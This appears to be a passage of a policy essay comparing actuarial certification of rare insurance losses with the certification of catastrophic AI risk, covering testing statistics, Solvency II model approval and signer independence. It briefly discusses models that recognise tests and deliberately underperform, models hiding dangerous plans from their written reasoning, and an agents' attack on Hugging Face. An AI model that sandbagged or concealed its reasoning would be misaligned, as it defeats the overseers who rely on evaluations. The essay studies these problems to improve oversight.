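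Companies have started to let outside assessors work inside them. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it would host four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods for controlling them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce agreed to spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of that.

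A legal right of access would be harder to weaken. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that draft EU rules on the European Commission's powers would cover every level of access a company gives its own employees.

### Writing standards for immature methods

One objection is that it is too early for such a standard. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports widespread questions about the state of evaluation science. Methods also go out of date quickly, and most of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research were out of date by February 2026. If a standard for AI tests took as long to write as ASOP 56, it would be obsolete by the time it was published.

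This is a strong argument against telling developers which tests to run or what score counts as safe, but a much weaker one against the seven duties in the table. A developer can say who chose an assumption regardless of whether it came from a benchmark, a survey or a guess. Saying so matters more when methods are immature, because readers have less reason to trust the result.

But even disclosure rules can favour one method. The specimen opinion works well for a risk that can be split into steps and badly for one where the parts of a system interact in complicated ways. If every developer had to use that format, researchers might neglect methods that produce a list of possible failures instead of a probability. A standard could reduce this danger by letting authors use another format if they explain why, as American actuaries can when they depart from a "should". It could also expire unless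 renewed, perhaps every two years, which is how often Florida revises its hurricane standards.

### Signers who protect themselves

Personal liability could make opinions less informative. A signer who fears a lawsuit might write that the chance of a catastrophe is between one in a billion and one in ten, a range nearly impossible to disprove but too wide to be useful. Signers might also avoid putting their doubts in writing. Charnock and colleagues mention that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, so a frank internal review could become evidence against the company that commissioned it.

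The rules for insurers partly address this, because they don't count a bad outcome as an error in the opinion. Someone who signs an AI risk report could likewise be liable for hiding a known error or ignoring obvious evidence, but not for an honest estimate that turned out badly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators' contracts include a promise that the company won't sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope, which they think would give evaluators less reason to soften their conclusions. But such a contract wouldn't stop victims of a disaster from suing, so legislators would have to decide how far to protect signers from lawsuits by third parties.

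A risk threshold would also discourage vagueness. If the limit were 1 in 1,000 and the regulator looked at the top of the range, the signer's upper estimate of "one in ten" would stop the release. The company would want a narrower range, and the signer would need evidence to justify one. The signer would also be under pressure to give a falsely precise range, so the threshold works only if a reviewer checks it.

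Regulators could also score signers on events that happen more often than catastrophes. One standard score for a 90% range adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and a lower score is better. Suppose two signers predict how many ways around a model's filters testers will find next quarter. One gives a range of 5 to 15, the other gives 0 to 100, and the testers find 17. Their scores are

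$$10 + 20 \times 2 = 50 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 100 + 0 = 100$$

The signer who gave the vague estimate scores worse, even though the estimate was correct. The method also penalizes overconfidence, since someone who gave a range of 5 to 6 would have scored 221. A good record at predicting holes in filters would be only weak evidence that someone can estimate a 1-in-20,000 risk, but that is more than anyone has about the people who make these estimates now.

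## Where the comparison with actuaries breaks down

Scoring signers on small, frequent events is a poor substitute for the feedback that most actuaries get from their work. A car insurer that underestimates its claims finds out within a few years and raises its prices. Nobody can correct an estimate of catastrophic AI risk that way. This lack of feedback is the most obvious difference between the two fields, though probably not the most serious.

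### Learning from events that haven't happened

Suppose a harm has a probability *p* of happening in each of *n* independent, comparable trials. The chance of seeing none at all is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, a developer that claims a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would need about 30,000 event-free years to support the claim from experience alone. Five developers that each ran one comparable system would need 6,000 years. For a limit of one in ten million a year, a single system would need 30 million years.

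Testing produces data faster than waiting years for it, but the same arithmetic applies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a model that responds safely to all 520 prompts in a test could still, at 95% confidence, have a failure rate as high as about 1 in 174. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass the same test about 95% of the time. Test prompts also tend to be variations on a few templates, so they aren't independent. If they come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

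Kaur doesn't conclude that testing is useless. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, 299 prompts are enough to catch it at least once with 95% probability. Skilled attackers can also learn much more than a fixed list of prompts can show. Suppose a team would find a way to make a dangerous model cause harm 90% of the time, but would manage this with an acceptable model only 10% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by

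$$\frac{1-0.9}{1-0.1} = \frac{1}{9}$$

If the team would succeed against an acceptable model 85% of the time, the odds fall by only a third. A developer therefore needs to know how often its testers succeed against a model with a known dangerous ability. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never publish the success rate.

Developers can also test the steps of a task separately. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse tasks that an AI agent can complete only by passing a series of milestones. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails eight tests at each. By their formula, those 32 failures are enough to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 for a single run through the task. If the agent had a 10% chance at each milestone, it would complete the task once in 10,000 runs, and it would fail all 32 tests only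 3.4% of the time:

$$0.9^{32} \approx 0.034$$

The claim gets weaker if the agent can keep trying. In one of the paper's examples, ten failures at each of four milestones support a claim of 1 in 100. That claim covers up to 169 attempts at individual milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

This saves a huge amount of testing, but it depends on the agent doing no better in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened earlier in the task, and the tests can't check that. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) has a similar limitation. It gives a rule for when to stop testing, which is once the chance of meeting a new kind of failure is probably below a chosen limit, but its basic version assumes that every test input is an independent draw from the same source.

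### How insurers certify a 1-in-200-year loss

Insurers also lack the data to test their most extreme estimates, yet European regulators approve them. The EU's Solvency II rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to absorb its losses over the next year with 99.5% probability. The legal text, in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, covers all quantifiable risks, including bad investments and operational failures as well as claims. By the rule of three, an insurer would need about 600 years without a loss exceeding its required capital to prove the 1-in-200 figure from experience.

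An insurer can calculate its requirement with a standard formula or apply to use its own model. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), which established Solvency II, the insurer's board must approve the application. The insurer then has to show the national supervisor that:

- the model plays an important role in running the business, which makes it harder to keep a flattering model just for the regulator
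- its assumptions are realistic, and it can justify them
- it regularly tests the results against experience and checks how much they depend on key assumptions
- its documentation identifies any circumstances in which the model doesn't work well

A model from an outside firm must meet the same requirements. The supervisor has six months to decide on a complete application and must give reasons for a rejection, according to EIOPA's *General provisions for the approval of full and partial internal models*.

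Supervisors can't verify the 1-in-200 figure directly. Insurers must compare their models with experience every year, but only "to the extent that data are reasonably available", according to EIOPA's *Validation tools*. They must also run a reverse stress test, which starts from the company's failure and works backwards to the most probable causes. Supervisors can ask insurers to run their models on a benchmark portfolio to check the calibration.

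There are good reasons to doubt the resulting numbers. A Society of Actuaries article (2017) argues that one can learn nothing about 200-year events from a few dozen observations. *Difficult Risks and Capital Models* (Frankland, Eshun and colleagues, 2013) reports that different curves fitted to the same history of UK share prices gave estimates of the 1-in-200 fall ranging from about 35% to 75%. An insurer with £1 billion in shares might therefore need anywhere from about £350 million to £750 million to cover that fall, depending on which curve its actuary chose.

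AIG and Fortis, two financial groups that governments later rescued, had published estimates for even rarer losses. AIG estimated its 1-in-2,000-year loss, and in 2008 it lost about five times that amount. Fortis put its 1-in-3,333-year loss at €17.6 billion and lost €28 billion. Frankland and colleagues say the models were missing important risks. Both cases show that a precise-looking estimate can be very wrong, but the estimates predate Solvency II, so they don't show that its approval process fails.

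Approved models also differ in their results. EIOPA (2026) compared how 22 participants from seven countries modelled market and credit risk, and found moderate to significant differences in some results. Supervisors already knew the reasons for some of these differences. EIOPA's *Non-Life Underwriting Risk Comparative Study in Internal Models* (2024) found that insurers with similar distributions of profit and loss could hold significantly different amounts of capital. National supervisors were following up with the outliers.

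Insurance regulators can approve an estimate that nobody can test directly, provided they can examine its parts and compare it with other companies' estimates. An AI regulator could make similar comparisons by asking every developer to estimate the risk from the same hypothetical model. But insurers can extrapolate from smaller losses of the same kind, such as those from ordinary storms and market falls. AI developers can do this for cybercrime, but it is much harder for loss of control.

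Insurance supervisors can also fall back on the standard formula if they reject an insurer's model. An AI regulator that rejected a developer's estimate would have no formula to use instead. It would have to block the system or let it go ahead without an accepted estimate.

### When last year's model is gone

A car insurer can learn from last year's claims because this year's drivers are much the same. But an AI developer may replace its model within months, and the new one may be able to do things the old one couldn't. If the old model had a million independent conversations without causing a particular harm, its rate of causing it is probably below 3 in a million. That record is weak evidence about the new model unless the two behave alike, and someone has to judge whether they do.

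The risk can also change while the model stays the same. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the abilities of frontier systems depend on prompts, connected tools, and the surrounding software. A model that was harmless as a chatbot might be dangerous once a customer lets it order laboratory supplies.

Insurers' businesses change as well, and Solvency II handles this sensibly. According to EIOPA's *Policy for changing the full and partial internal models*, when the supervisor first approves a model, it also approves a list of which changes count as major and which as minor. The insurer can make minor changes on its own but needs permission in advance for major ones. An AI regulator and a developer could similarly agree that certain changes, such as a new training run, a new type of tool or ten times as many agents, invalidate an old risk estimate.

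The European timetable would be a problem, though. If a regulator took six months to decide on each major change and a developer had a new model ready every three months, about two models would always be waiting. The regulator would have to work faster or the developer slow down.

Even a fast process would only make developers update their estimates at the right times, without giving them relevant experience to base the new estimates on. When actuaries adjust losses from an old hurricane, they can count the houses built since the storm. Benchmarks measure some differences between two AI models, but nobody has a reliable way to convert those differences into a change in catastrophic risk.

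### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a hurricane, which does the same damage whether or not anyone is studying it, an AI model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect.

A clean record could be much less valuable if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 30,000 tests but recognises 90% of them, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Only the other 3,000 are evidence of how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate in those conditions is about 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit on that rate. The developer may not know how many of the tests the model recognised.

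Using many kinds of test might not help much. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it suspects it is being tested, that strategy affects all the results, so ten tests may reveal little more than one. Testing milestones separately has the same weakness, because a model might fail a milestone on purpose and pass it later.

Actuaries also deal with people who respond to incentives. Solvency II requires insurers to allow for how customers will use the options in their contracts, which Equitable Life failed to do adequately with its guarantees. But insurers later see which options customers actually use. The closest equivalent for AI is to monitor models in use and feed the results into the next estimate. This should work for harms that start small, but it would not help if the first serious failure were catastrophic.

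### Capital and release decisions

Insurers hold capital because their estimates will sometimes be wrong. Suppose an insurer expects €100 million in claims, sets aside that amount, and holds another €40 million in capital, the amount Solvency II requires. If the claims come to €120 million, it can pay them all and have €20 million left.

The supervisor would also have time to act. Solvency II sets a second, lower capital requirement, which must normally be between 25% and 45% of the full one. For this insurer, the minimum might be €15 million. With €20 million left, the insurer is short of capital but hasn't reached the point where the law considers the risk to its customers unacceptable.

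An AI developer uses its estimate to decide whether to train or release a system. If the true risk is 100 times higher than the estimate, there is no equivalent of an insurer's reserve to cover the error. Money can compensate businesses for a ransomware attack, but it can't make up for a pandemic that kills 100 million people, and human extinction would leave nobody to compensate. A developer also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

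The 1-in-200 standard makes sense only because insurers' failures are usually recoverable. An insurer that just meets it each year could have a chance of up to 0.5% a year of losing more than its capital. Over 20 years, if the years are independent, that adds up to

$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 0.095$$

or nearly 10%. Society can live with this because a failed insurer may still pay much of what it owes, and its customers can move to another company. Few people would accept the same odds of a disaster that killed millions. An AI regulator could copy the way Europe approves insurers' models, but it shouldn't copy the number.

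Developers can create other kinds of buffer, such as releasing a model to 1,000 people before releasing it to a million. Suppose each user independently has a one in a million chance per month of causing a serious accident with it. In the first month, the chance of at least one accident is 1 in 1,000 with the small release and about 63% with the large one. The small release is much safer because it has so few users, but that also means it reveals little about the accident rate. A month without accidents among 1,000 users shows only that the monthly rate is probably below 3 in 1,000 per user, so a full release could still be disastrous.

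Extreme harms also make it difficult to weigh costs and benefits. Feakins and colleagues observe that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe can make the severity of a risk seem infinite. One in a billion multiplied by an infinite loss is still infinite, so the calculation gives the same result for a careful developer and a reckless one. They point to the safety engineering principle of making risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This helps a developer decide whether another safeguard is worth its cost, but it doesn't create a reserve. If the regulator is wrong to accept the remaining risk, the safeguards have to work.

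### What could happen to an employed signer

Employed actuaries face pressure from managers too, but they have a professional body outside the company and a credential they keep if they lose their job. An AI risk assessor who loses a job at a frontier developer has few similar employers to apply to.

A dispute at OpenAI illustrates the problem. On 9 October 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, but it gave no more specific reasons.

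The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

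These accounts don't establish who was right. OpenAI may have had evidence of a serious breach that it couldn't publish, and a company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. The dispute also didn't concern a signed risk estimate. But it shows that an employee who signs one could lose their job if the company thinks they shared too much with an outside reviewer, while sharing too little would weaken the review.

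An actuarial body couldn't have prevented the dismissals either. But if AI developers had to notify a regulator when they replaced a signer, as American insurers do with their actuaries, the regulator would get written accounts from both the company and the signer, including details too sensitive to publish. Another rule could specify in advance what a signer may show an approved reviewer, so the company couldn't treat those disclosures as misconduct.

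Outside reviewers can face pressure too. The European rules reproduced by EIOPA require insurers to consider how independent their model validators are. This includes looking at employees' responsibilities and whom they report to, and at how the insurer pays outside validators and what other work they do for it. An AI regulator could adopt this rule almost unchanged.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

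A second opinion is most valuable when the second person makes different mistakes. Suppose five reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a flaw in a risk estimate. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they all miss it is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000. But suppose one flaw in 20 depends on an assumption that all five reviewers share, so nobody notices it. The chance that they all miss a flaw is then at least 5%, or 5,000 times higher. Hiring another 50 reviewers from the same background wouldn't reduce it.

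Reviewers of AI risk estimates are in real danger of making the same mistakes, because a few developers build the most capable models and many of the reviewers have worked with them. They may also rely on the same benchmarks. For instance, if everyone assumes that a model would reveal a dangerous plan in its written reasoning, every reviewer might approve a model that has learned to keep such plans out of it. Experts can also be wrong in the same direction, as many were about how soon AI would match specialists in virology.

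Insurers can also think too much alike, as AIG and Fortis show. But there are many insurance companies, and their mistakes eventually show up in claims. Even the large disagreements between Florida's hurricane models are a little reassuring, because they suggest that the modellers don't all think alike.

Professional standards could make shared mistakes worse. Frankland and colleagues explain that auditors judge whether an assumption is reasonable partly by comparing it with common market practice. When data are scarce, the range auditors consider reasonable may be narrower than the statistical uncertainty. An AI assessor whose estimate was ten times higher than everyone else's might then have to justify it at length, while five assessors who had copied the same mistake would have little to explain.

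The same paper finds that the industry focuses most on choosing parameters, although the choice of which risks to include usually matters more. A standard that made AI developers justify each number in a formula could lead them to do the same. They might spend weeks debating whether a safeguard fails 2% or 3% of the time without asking whether an attacker could bypass it.

A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring at least one reviewer from a different field and publishing dissenting estimates. It could also require a reverse stress test, in which reviewers assume that a catastrophe has happened and work out the most likely cause. This may reveal a cause that everyone had overlooked, although reviewers with the same blind spots could still miss it.

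### Which differences better rules could fix

Rules can change what people have to do, but they can't supply missing evidence or make irreversible decisions reversible. The table starts with the difference that rules could do most to reduce.

| Difference | Could better rules fix it? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Mostly. They could protect signers' contact with reviewers and require companies to report disagreements | Few employers and a dependence on them for access |
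| Shared error | Partly. They could require dissent, outside specialists and reverse stress tests | Assumptions that nobody thinks to question |
| Change | Partly. They could specify which changes require a new estimate | Little relevant experience with each new model |
| Feedback | Slightly. They could make developers report incidents and score their forecasts of common events | No direct check on the probability of a catastrophe |
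| Behaviour under testing | Very little. They could require developers to disclose signs that a model recognised a test | A scientific problem that no disclosure can solve |
| Use of the estimate | Not for extreme catastrophes. They could require staged releases or wider safety margins | No way to repair the harm if the estimate is wrong |

The differences in the last three rows apply in full to loss of control but matter much less for ransomware, where an AI risk assessor's job could become fairly similar to an actuary's.
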